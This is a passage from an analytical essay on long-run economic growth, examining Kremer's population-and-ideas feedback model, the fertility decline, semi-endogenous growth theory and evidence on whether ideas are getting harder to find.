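The rule works reasonably well from 1500 to 1940, apart from disasters such as the Thirty Years' War. It fits antiquity much less well than the figure of 92% suggests. Population growth between 5000 and 4000 BCE was more than ten times what the rule predicts, but both rates are so small that the error hardly affects the 92% figure. Growth also fell from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE to 0.04% between the years 1 and 1000, even though the population was larger. Kremer suggests that settling new land may have raised early growth.

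He also argues that the trend doesn't depend on the industrial revolution, because growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. That is true, but the first average combines the fast growth of the last millennium BCE with thousands of years of very slow growth. There is quite good evidence that growth accelerated over ten thousand years, but much weaker evidence that each rise in population produced a matching rise in growth.

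The data could also be wrong. Estimates before 200 BCE come from archaeology, and scholars may have filled gaps with a pattern in mind. Kremer replies that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas is his main source, seem to assume that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which would work against his theory. Random errors would also work against it, because an estimate that is too low makes a small population appear to grow fast in the next period. Three other sets of estimates also show growth rising with population, as do separate figures for Europe, China and India.

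### Five isolated regions

World totals can't separate the effect of population from that of anything else that rose at the same time. Comparing modern countries doesn't help much either, because ideas spread across borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer, because it made better use of technology that others had invented. A fair test has to compare regions that couldn't learn from one another.

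Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

By 1500 these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in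 this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Kremer then tried to predict population density in 1500, assuming that every region started at the same density and had equally good land. He chose the value of g/m that made the prediction for the Old World match its actual density.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
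| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is about six times too low. It does worse on the Old World. The value of g/m that Kremer needed is also about six times higher than the one from his world data. With that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500, when his own figure for the world is 0.25%, and would have reached infinity in about 1573. Kremer acknowledges the mismatch in g/m and suggests several partial explanations, including a larger population in 10,000 BCE than he had assumed. The ranking may still be informative, but the model's quantities are unreliable.

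### Objections to the regional test

Five regions are a small sample, and the odds of 1 in 120 hold only if nothing else could have put them in this order. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with a better supply of plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which alone might explain why Australians didn't take up farming. This is hard to separate from Kremer's explanation because a larger landmass tends to have both more people and more wild species. Land quality also matters, since more than half of Australia is desert.

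Comparing Tasmania with mainland Australia avoids some of these difficulties. Neither population farmed, so crops and livestock can't explain the gap in their tools, and most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. A small population may struggle to preserve old skills as well as to invent new ones. Kremer's basic model leaves out forgetting, though he notes that adding it could make technology go backwards in a small enough group. But this comparison covers only two societies, and the loss of a few tools could have had local causes.

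Kremer adds the examples of ancient Britain and Japan, which both fell behind their neighbours after rising seas cut them off. Immigrants brought farming to Britain around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. These cases show that isolation slows progress, as one would expect if ideas are non-rival, but they are weaker evidence on whether a larger population invents more.

China and India are apparent counterexamples because they had enormous populations but contributed little to modern research when Kremer was writing. Kremer answers that crowding can make people poorer, and poor people may have less chance to invent. But extra people would reduce total discovery only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income, assuming land's share is one third. With capital included and land's share at a tenth, it would have to rise faster than the seventh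 power. That seems unlikely, but differences in institutions could still outweigh population for centuries. Kremer accepts this and claims only that such differences average out over very long periods.

Later work on pre-industrial growth gives the loop mixed support. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to GWP up to 1600 and estimated B at 0.18, compared with 0.55 for the full series. Growth still accelerates at that value, but so mildly that the median date for explosive growth moves to 2951. Starting the data in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE raises B to 0.50, so the estimate depends heavily on a few very uncertain ancient figures. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed Davidson's report, found very little evidence of smooth acceleration in the pre-industrial data, which he considered highly unreliable. He also doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution.

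The loop alone may not fully explain the sudden rise in living standards in the 19th century. Davidson describes a model built around the loop, published by Jones in 2001, that fits this rise better when it includes changes in institutions, such as patents and property rights, that let inventors keep more of the income from their ideas. Davidson thinks the loop was probably important to very long-run growth but wasn't the only cause. That seems about right, because the loop is better at explaining why growth could keep accelerating than why particular bursts came when they did.

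## How falling fertility broke the link from output to people

The loop between people, output and ideas speeds up growth only while extra output leads to extra people. In the late 19th century, families in the richest countries began having fewer children even though they could afford more. Income per person there stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and in several models of long-run growth, the fall in fertility causes this.

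### The demographic account

In Davidson's account, more output before about 1880 meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. After that, more output meant richer and better-educated people, who had fewer children. Rising output therefore no longer expanded the labour force, and capital and technology alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Growth in frontier economies became steady instead, as a rising number of researchers made up for the rising difficulty of research.

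European records support the claim that rising output used to increase population. Galor and Weil report in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, final version 2000) that total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% from 1700 to 1820. Population growth absorbed about two thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. Population grew 40% as fast as output from 1820 to 1870, and 20% as fast from 1929 to 1990. The link was weakening well before 1880, so 1880 is only a rough date for a gradual change.

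Davidson calls labour accumulable only if a rise in output makes the population grow faster, other things being equal. In rich countries after 1880, a rise in output made the population grow more slowly, so labour was no longer accumulable, even though the population kept growing.

The claim that capital and technology couldn't keep growth accelerating without labour is the least secure step. Once population stops responding to output, the fixed share m includes labour as well as land. If the two together account for two thirds of output, growth accelerates only if λ/(1−φ) is above two thirds, whereas the threshold was previously a third or less. Davidson's cautious estimate of φ = −2.1 gives a ratio of 0.32 (with λ at 1), which is far too low. But Kremer's estimates give a ratio of 2, and growth would then have kept accelerating if societies could turn output into research without needing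 more people. If research does need people, a fixed number of researchers make slower percentage progress over time whenever φ is below 1. Falling births therefore explain the end of acceleration only if money can't replace researchers or ideas get harder to find quite fast.

### Why families got smaller

Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. Galor and Weil, and later Jones, tried to explain this through parents' choices.

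In Galor and Weil's model, parents divide their time between work and children, and a child who goes to school takes more of it. Families comfortably above subsistence spend a fixed fraction of their time on children, so the number of children they have is that fraction divided by the time each child needs. Suppose parents spend 20% of their time on children, and a child without schooling takes 10%. Each parent then has two children, and because children have only one parent in this model, the population doubles every generation. If schooling takes another 10% per child, each parent has one child and the population stays the same size.

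In Galor and Weil's model, parents choose schooling for their children because technology is changing, and their income doesn't affect that choice. Galor and Weil took this idea from the economist Theodore Schultz. Where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods change quickly, what parents know goes out of date, and children benefit from being able to work out new methods themselves. In the model, nobody goes to school until technical progress passes a certain speed.

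For thousands of years, progress is too slow to make educating children worthwhile. Population grows slowly, and because more people have more ideas, progress gradually speeds up until it passes the threshold at which parents begin to educate their children. Educated children speed up progress, which makes schooling more valuable still. Population growth rises at first, because higher income also frees the poor from spending nearly all their time earning enough to eat, and they use some of that time to raise more children. It falls only when most families are well above subsistence, because extra income then no longer leads them to have more children, while faster progress still leads them to invest more in schooling.

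Jones gives a simpler reason in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, published in a journal in 2001). Raising children takes time, and a higher wage makes that time more expensive. A higher wage also lets people afford more of everything, including children. For the very poor, the gain in income matters more, because a small rise in the wage greatly increases what they have left after buying food. For the rich, the cost of time matters more, so they have fewer children as wages rise. This result assumes that people are fairly willing to trade children for consumption. With a different value for one parameter, fertility would keep rising with income.

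Jones's model also includes deaths, which Galor and Weil leave out. He fitted it to annual death rates of around 5% at $250 of income per person and 1% at $5,000, though he describes some of these figures as guesses. As countries get richer, death rates fall first and birth rates later, so population growth rises and then falls.

In Europe, mortality fell and fertility rose before fertility began to decline. A baby born in the 1740s could expect to live 33 years in England but only 25 in France. A century later, the figure was 40 in both countries. Galor and Weil cite an estimate by the economic historian Robert Fogel that better nutrition accounts for 85% of the fall in French mortality between 1785 and 1870. Fertility also rose in most of Western Europe, mainly because more people married. It peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Annual births per 1,000 English women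 aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century.

Schooling in England and Wales rose from an average of 2.3 years for people born around 1803 to 5.2 years for those born around 1854 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Much of the increase came before births began to fall. Galor and Weil's model allows for this delay, because rising incomes can hide schooling's effect on births for a while, but that allowance makes the theory harder to test. The first half of their mechanism has better evidence. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that schooling became more valuable and more children enrolled when the Green Revolution brought new crop varieties to India.

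Women's wages may have mattered too. In a 1996 model, Galor and Weil argued that women earn more relative to men in developed economies, which raises the income a family gives up when a mother stays at home. But comparisons between countries suggest that the share of women in the labour force first falls and then rises as incomes grow. If rich countries followed the same path, women's work probably explains the small families of the late 20th century better than it explains the first fall in births.

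The dates for England and Germany count slightly against Jones's explanation. Germany was considerably poorer, so if income alone decided when births fell, the decline should have started much later there than in England, and it did not. A shared cause such as faster technical change fits better. On the other hand, Davidson points out that in Galor and Weil's model, slower progress should lead to larger families, which would eventually speed progress up again. Productivity growth in rich countries has slowed since the 1970s, but their families have not become larger. Either explanation is enough for the demographic account, because in both, births fall as a result of the growth that the loop produced.

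### Steady growth from a growing population

Falling fertility might explain why acceleration stopped, but income per person at the frontier then grew at about 2% a year for more than a century. A semi-endogenous growth model explains this with the growth of research effort. It uses the equation for discovery from before, with the number of researchers, R, in place of the whole population, so the growth rate of technology is

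g·R^λ/A^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If R grows by n a year, the top grows by λn. The bottom grows by 1−φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of technology = λn/(1−φ)

In the simplest version, with no land or capital, income per person also grows at this rate, λn/(1−φ). Growth moves towards that rate from above or below. If technology is growing faster, the difficulty of research rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. If technology is growing more slowly, research effort rises faster than difficulty, and growth speeds up.

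With Kremer's estimates, λ/(1−φ) is 2, so 1% growth in research effort gives 2% growth in income per person. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues more recently estimated the ratio at around a third, so 1% growth in research effort gives only about 0.33% growth in income. At that ratio, research effort must grow by about 6% a year to sustain 2% income growth, which is possible only while a rising share of people become researchers.

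Jones's model includes land, which a growing population has to share among more people. If researchers are a constant share of the population, income per person then grows at

(λ/(1−φ) − m) × n

where m is land's share. The bracket also decided whether growth accelerated in Kremer's model. When output determined the number of people, a positive bracket meant that growth kept speeding up. When population grows at a rate set by something else, a positive bracket means that income per person grows steadily. The same equation for ideas can therefore describe both the acceleration before 1880 and the steady growth after it, which is the best theoretical argument for the demographic account.

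Few other theories explain steady growth as easily, and many require some parameter to have exactly the right value. Romer's 1990 model, for example, sets φ to exactly 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If φ were slightly lower, growth would gradually fade, and if it were slightly higher, output would become infinite in finite time. The model also implies that growth should accelerate when the number of researchers rises, but growth didn't accelerate in response to the enormous rise in the 20th century.

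A semi-endogenous model produces steady growth for any φ below 1, but only if research effort grows at a steady rate, which is also a strong assumption. Davidson considers it about 75% likely that exponential population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income per person. The most interesting alternative he discusses is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto. In that model, growth attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and so keep the growth rate steady without any parameter needing an exact value. But the model also implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if governments banned new firms. Davidson finds both implications implausible.

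The semi-endogenous model also predicts that growth will slow. A country can expand research faster than its population by training more scientists, but the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%, so eventually research effort can grow no faster than the population. The United Nations' projections imply average population growth of just under 0.4% a year between 2024 and the mid-2080s. That supports income growth of about 0.8% a year if the multiplier is 2, and only about 0.1% if it is a third.

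Growth wouldn't drop to these rates immediately. The equation implies that when growth is close to its steady rate, half of the remaining gap closes in about 0.7/(λn) years, which is 70 years if λ is 1 and research effort grows by 1% a year. Some of today's growth may therefore reflect population growth from decades ago.

### If the population shrinks

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) asks what happens if population growth turns negative and stays there. Many theorists had assumed that the population would grow or level off. If it levels off, a semi-endogenous model still allows income per person to rise without limit, but more and more slowly. If it shrinks at a constant rate, income per person approaches a ceiling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson that argues the world's population will decline.

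There is a ceiling because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of thinking. If a population of 8 billion declined by 1% a year forever, people would live a total of about 800 billion more years. With a constant population, that total would grow without limit.

In Jones's model, the eventual level of income per person, as a multiple of today's, is

[1 + (1−φ)x/(λη)]^(1/(1−φ))

where x is the current growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. Jones sets both at 1% a year. The table gives the result for the two sets of values from Bloom and colleagues and for a model like Romer's, in which ideas don't get harder to find.

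| λ | φ | Final income per person compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.6 times |
| 3/4 | −1 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 1 (limit of the formula) | 2.7 times |

Income growing by 1% a year would reach 2.7 times its present level within a century and keep rising. Even in the most favourable case here, income never exceeds that level if the population is shrinking.

Better education could make up for falling numbers for a while. Jones doubts it could do so forever, because every generation starts from scratch. Sixteen years of schooling may make each generation highly skilled, but for skill to keep growing exponentially, the same sixteen years would have to produce more skill in each new generation. He says studies of individual earnings haven't found this.

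Jones also considers a version in which parents choose how many children to have. They have too few from society's point of view, because they don't consider that their children's ideas would benefit everyone else. A government could correct this by encouraging larger families, but if it waits too long, the best policy may be to let the population keep shrinking. By then new ideas add very little to the existing stock, so an extra child is worth hardly more to society than to its parents.

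Fertility in rich countries is already low enough to make this a realistic possibility. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones cites 2019 United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for both China and high-income countries as a group, 1.4 for Japan, and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the United Nations' 2024 projections, gives a world average of 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1.

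In its 2024 revision, the United Nations projected 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than it had projected a decade earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the earlier projections gave only about a 30% chance that the population would peak this century. The largest projected decline is in China, from 1.4 billion people to 633 million by 2100, or about 1% a year, the rate in Jones's example.

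The projected fall in world population between the mid-2080s and 2100, though, is less than 0.1% a year. The Empty Planet is therefore a possibility for later centuries, and forecasts of family size that far ahead are very unreliable. Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, could become a larger share of the population and reverse the trend. His result is more useful as a warning that economic growth may depend on births more than it seems to, even in countries with enough workers to feed everyone.

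### Does the timing fit?

Popular versions of the demographic account often date the break to around 1960, when world population growth stopped rising. In these versions, money once bought food that supported more people, some of whom became inventors. When richer families stopped having more children, machines could still replace farm workers but not inventors, so growth in output stopped accelerating too.

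This seems to fit the world totals, but the date is six decades too late for the frontier. It is also too late to explain the fall in GWP growth in the 1970s, because babies take about twenty years to become researchers.

Davidson's date of 1880 fits the frontier much better. If anything, growth looks to have responded too quickly to falling fertility. Fewer births in 1880 would not have reduced the workforce until the late 1890s at the earliest, and because the stock of researchers and the difficulty of research both adjust slowly, growth should have kept rising for some time.

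In Jones's 1999 simulation, population growth peaks in 2025, but growth in consumption per person keeps rising until about 2125. The simulation matches the world's population history up to the late 20th century exactly, because Jones chose the size of the past shocks to fit it, and then runs forward without further shocks. The length of the delay depends on the model's parameters, and Jones set φ at 1/2, which makes ideas get harder to find fairly slowly. Still, a model built around the loop can keep accelerating long after population growth has peaked, so one would not expect falling births alone to halt acceleration at the frontier almost immediately.

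The simulation's dates are badly wrong. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, about 60 years earlier than in the model, and growth in world income per person peaked in the same decade. The simulated population also reaches about 25 billion by 2100. One likely reason is that Jones treats the world as a single economy, in which death rates, and then birth rates, fall only after people become rich. Real countries can adopt medicine from richer ones, so their death rates can fall before they become rich themselves.

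World population growth kept rising for eighty years after births began to fall in Europe, because deaths in poorer countries fell long before births did. Galor and Weil note that countries poorer than 19th-century Europe have had much faster population growth than Europe ever did, because they imported health technology. *Fertility and Growth* (Galor, 2012) describes the demographic transition as having swept the world since the end of the 19th century, but it reached different countries at different times. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, when falling births in some countries began to outweigh falling deaths in others.

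The old loop therefore only partly explains growth between 1880 and the 1960s. In Malthus's account, people survived because their own society produced more food, but in much of the 20th century they survived because of vaccines and other methods from abroad, even where local output had hardly risen. In a review of world GDP estimates, the economist Bradford DeLong (1998) notes that, by Kremer's calculations, population growth stayed roughly proportional to population until 1950. So the hyperbola kept fitting for about seventy years after the richest countries had stopped turning extra output into extra children. This makes its good fit before 1880 somewhat weaker evidence for the loop, because the curve could evidently continue without that mechanism.

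If all these extra people had been able to do research, growth at the frontier should have accelerated until at least the 1960s. It didn't, so this account holds only if most of them couldn't. That is a reasonable assumption for people who had little schooling and lived far from any laboratory. Jones makes the same distinction in his 2022 article, where the population that matters for living standards is the combined population of the countries that create ideas. Because ideas spread, a small country can benefit from research done in all of those countries.

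With that assumption, the account can fit both dates. Frontier growth stopped accelerating because births fell in the countries that did the research, and world population growth peaked later because poorer countries went through the transition later. But the second event had little to do with the first. The assumption also weakens the original model, in which everyone has the same chance of inventing something. If billions of people can be left out of research in the 20th century, schooling and institutions matter a great deal, and they may have mattered as much in earlier centuries.

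Jones's simulation gives a similar result. The number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of about 110,000 between 25,000 BCE and the 20th century. Population accounts for a factor of 108, existing knowledge for a factor of 4, and the share of output that goes to inventors for a factor of 245. Much of that last increase comes in the 20th century, when birth rates in frontier countries were low. If Jones keeps the inventors' share at its 19th-century level, the industrial revolution arrives more than 300 years later. He inferred these changes from population data, so the exact factors deserve little trust. But frontier countries undoubtedly put far more people into research after 1900 than before.

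In these models, research effort drives progress, yet for at least the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at a constant rate. This is the most serious difficulty for an explanation based on births alone. Fewer births may have kept research effort from growing even faster, but they can't explain why so many more researchers produced no acceleration. Explaining that requires the further claim that research has become harder. Even if the world's population stops growing, more researchers from China, India and other countries could sustain growth for some decades as their schools and universities improve.

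## Whether ideas became too hard to find

If research had become hard enough by about 1900, growth would have stopped accelerating even if families had stayed large. This is the main alternative to the demographic account, and it would also explain why growth didn't speed up when the number of researchers rose so much.

This claim is stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find at all (φ below 1), which may have been true since the Stone Age. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, a discussion site about technological progress, argues that ideas do get harder to find but that people also get better at finding them, and that the second effect has usually been stronger over the long run. The rival account is true only if research became so difficult that even a population that kept growing with output couldn't have kept up.

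### Measuring the productivity of research

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The Jones here is Charles Jones, whose growth models appeared in earlier sections. The article starts from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers once improved technology by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. In Romer's 1990 model, research productivity is constant. Bloom and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis.

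They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, objects to this definition. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, making them more than 30 million times as dense, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. In a longer working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways. The objection is fair as a complaint about the word "harder", but acceleration means a rise in the percentage growth rate, so percentages are the right measure here.

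"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of research in the US economy as a whole by the growth of total factor productivity, averaged over each decade. It measures the input by national spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. The paper divides this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of highly skilled people the money could have hired.

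By this measure, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, so the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort. If effort rises 23-fold and growth stays the same, measured research productivity must fall 23-fold, whatever the reason growth didn't rise.

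### Chips, crops and medicine

A growing economy produces more kinds of goods, and if researchers spread out across them, the number working on each kind might stay constant. Research could then be as productive as ever within each field while appearing less productive in national totals. This happens in Peretto's model, where new firms spread research more thinly. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied narrow fields in which they could measure both progress and effort.

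The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, around 35% a year, held steady for nearly half a century. But by 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with two measures of research spending on each crop. Research productivity fell by roughly 5% a year on average from 1969 to 2009. It rose slightly for cotton on one of the measures, the only increase among all the cases the paper summarises.

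In medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that the number of new drugs relative to research effort had fallen by 3.5% a year since 1970. For cancer and heart disease, it compared reductions in mortality with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Research productivity on these measures fell by between 0.6% a year for cancer as a whole, using publications, and 10.1% a year for breast cancer, using trials. In two of the cancer series, it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field can become easier to find for a while.

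"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also studied companies on the US stock market, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by around 10% a year on average. This is the weakest of the tests, since a firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides its research. The main sample also excludes any decade in which a firm shrank, although relaxing that rule made little difference.

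Research productivity may have declined partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and were working in larger teams. Established firms may also be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower measured research productivity even if good ideas were as plentiful as before.

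### From research productivity to φ

If λ is 1, research productivity falls 1−φ times as fast as technology improves, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 1−φ. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year while TFP grew by roughly 1.6%. The ratio is about 3.1, so φ is −2.1, the figure Davidson uses. In the working paper, the ratio is 3.4, so φ is −2.4.

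The table gives the working paper's estimates for several fields, converted to φ. Where there are two figures, they come from the two measures of research spending.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | φ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% | −3.5 or −6.2 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% or −6.1% | −2.7 or −5.8 |
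| Cotton, 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% | 1.9 or −1.5 |
| Listed firms, by sales, over three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

Chip research has the mildest diminishing returns of any field with a consistent decline in research productivity, even though its productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. The chip industry increased its research effort 18-fold and achieved a vast improvement, whereas corn breeders achieved a modest one. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers.

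Because the range is so wide, the average of −2.1 can also change as the relative importance of fields changes. An economy that moved its research into fields like chips would have a higher φ.

This number applies only to growth models that measure technology the way Bloom and colleagues do. They use TFP, so a 1% improvement means 1% more output from the same workers and capital. Many growth models instead measure technology by how much it multiplies each person's work. If labour accounts for 65% of output, a 1% improvement of that kind raises output by only 0.65%. Technology on this measure must therefore have grown by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.6%, and the same research data give a φ of about −1.0.

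The choice of productivity measure doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, as long as the same measure is used throughout. With TFP, the key ratio λ/(1−φ) is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. With the other measure, the ratio must be multiplied by 0.65, which gives 0.65/2.0, again about 0.32. Using 2.0 as if it were the TFP figure would give 0.5, which is far too high. Kremer's condition for acceleration uses TFP, so the estimate of φ as −2.1 can be used in it directly.

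Changing λ hardly affects the ratio either. If λ is 3/4 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, the same data imply a φ of about −1.5 and a ratio of 0.31. So economists can be much more confident about the ratio than about φ.

### Doubts about the count of researchers

The 23-fold rise in research effort may be an overestimate. National accounts capture a corporate laboratory's budget better than the time a mechanic spends improving a machine, and such informal invention was probably more important in the 1930s. If true research effort rose only 10-fold, φ would be about −1.4 and the ratio about 0.41. φ would reach −0.5 if effort had risen only about 3.5-fold, which is hard to believe given how much universities, government laboratories and company research have grown.

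Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, so the average researcher produces less even if ideas are no harder to find. The decline in research productivity would then end when the share of people in research stopped rising. Dividing research spending by graduate earnings only partly corrects for this, because a graduate's salary may not reflect talent for research.

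Errors in measuring TFP could instead make the estimate of φ too high. If some TFP growth came from opening professions to women and people of colour, new ideas contributed less than total TFP growth. The same research effort would then have produced even less, and φ would be below −2.1.

### Are patents getting harder to produce?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide data cover research spending and productivity growth, but not ideas themselves. Bloom and colleagues infer from these data that the problem is finding ideas, but it could instead be turning ideas into growth.

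To separate these two steps, Fort and colleagues matched US patents to confidential Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. The original puzzle also appears in their data, where research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. They then used patents as a measure of ideas and tested in four ways for a decline.

They first divided the number of patents by research spending. This ratio fell among listed companies, which most earlier studies relied on, but rose across all firms. It also rose across all firms when they weighted patents by later citations. Listed companies had become a worse guide to invention, partly because invention had moved away from manufacturing. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, meaning those that differ most from earlier patents and most resemble later ones, fell from 73% to 12%.

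They next asked how many more patents a firm gets when it increases its own research spending. In the late 1970s, doubling research spending was associated with about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 40% more. The return has improved, but these are correlations, and a firm that has a promising idea and then spends more on it would produce the same pattern.

The third test compares the average number of patents in each period after allowing for research spending. It comes closest to testing φ, because it would capture any effect of the growing stock of knowledge on all firms at once. Fort and colleagues ran it in 18 versions and found a clear decline in only two. But the test would also capture any change in how readily the patent office grants patents, which could hide a decline in real ideas.

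Their fourth test partly addresses the worry that patents had become easier to get but less valuable. If they had, growth in a firm's patents should have become a weaker predictor of growth in its sales per worker. Instead, the link was strongest in the most recent years. The part of growth that patents don't explain did weaken, especially after 2002. Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell".

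The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Suppose that each unit of research produces as many patents as ever, but a 1% larger stock of patents raises TFP by only 0.32%. Then φ is 0 when measured in patents, so ideas aren't getting harder to find in the ordinary sense, but it is still −2.1 when measured in TFP. Steady TFP growth requires the stock of patents to grow by a steady percentage, which takes ever more research. Whether growth accelerates depends on the whole chain from research to output, and the limit can be either how many ideas research produces or how much those ideas raise output.

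The result changes only if something outside research, such as regulation or weaker competition, has been holding growth back. The ratio of 0.32 would then be too low, because research would have raised output more under better conditions. Fort and colleagues' results make such a constraint more plausible for recent decades, but their data start in 1977 and so can't show what happened around 1900. Many ideas are also never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that those might be the ones that have become scarcer.

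### Demography against diminishing returns

The ratio of 0.32 is above a land share of 0.1 to 0.3, but below the fixed share m of about 0.65 that applies once labour no longer grows with output. Growth should therefore have accelerated before the demographic transition and stopped accelerating afterwards. The same φ gives the right answer for both periods, and only the response of births to output has to change.

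The next table repeats this comparison for other values of φ, with λ set to 1. The last column assumes that only people can do research and that their number depends on population, regardless of output.

| φ | λ/(1−φ) | Population follows output, land share 0.1 | Population follows output, land share 0.3 | Output buys research, fixed share 0.65 | Research effort follows population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
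| 0 | 1.00 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates | steady |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | accelerates | accelerates | barely accelerates | steady |
| −1 | 0.50 | accelerates | accelerates | slows or steady | steady |
| −2.1 | 0.32 | accelerates | barely accelerates | slows or steady | steady |
| −2.4 | 0.29 | accelerates | just fails | slows or steady | steady |
| −4 | 0.20 | accelerates | fails | slows or steady | steady |

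Diminishing returns could have ended acceleration by themselves, without fertility playing a part, only if φ were low enough to prevent acceleration even with land as the only fixed input. If land's share is 0.1, φ would have to be below −9, far lower than any estimate here. If land's share is 0.3, the cut-off is about −2.3, which lies between the published estimate and the working-paper estimate. The rival account therefore depends heavily on how important land still was. Agriculture was already a fairly small part of the richest economies by 1900, so the lower shares seem more realistic.

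If output can be spent directly on research, as equipment and materials, falling births could have ended acceleration on their own only with φ below about −0.5. If people do the research, any φ below 1 is enough.

The second case better fits Bloom and colleagues' figures, which measure research by the number of people the money could hire. Workers as a group receive a fairly constant share of output, so wages rise about as fast as output per worker. A country that always spends 3% of its output on research will therefore hire about the same share of its workforce as researchers however rich it gets.

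Testing the other case properly would require adjusting research spending for ordinary inflation instead of graduate pay. Since pay has generally risen faster than prices, research effort would have grown even more, and φ would be even lower. If graduate pay outpaced prices by 1.5% a year, for example, φ would be about −3 and the ratio 0.25. Either way, φ appears to be below the threshold of −0.5 for the US economy as a whole, though it would not be for an economy whose research resembled the chip industry's.

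### Could φ have been the same throughout history?

In a more plausible version of the rival account, research became harder, though not impossibly hard. Nobody has measured research effort before the 1930s well enough to estimate φ directly, but Kremer's population data give a rough indirect check.

In Kremer's model, with income held at subsistence, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power λ − m(1−φ). In his data, population rose from 5 million in 5000 BCE to 900 million in 1800, a factor of 180, while its growth rate rose from 0.034% to 0.58% a year, a factor of 17. That implies an exponent of about 0.55, which happens to match Roodman's estimate of B for GWP.

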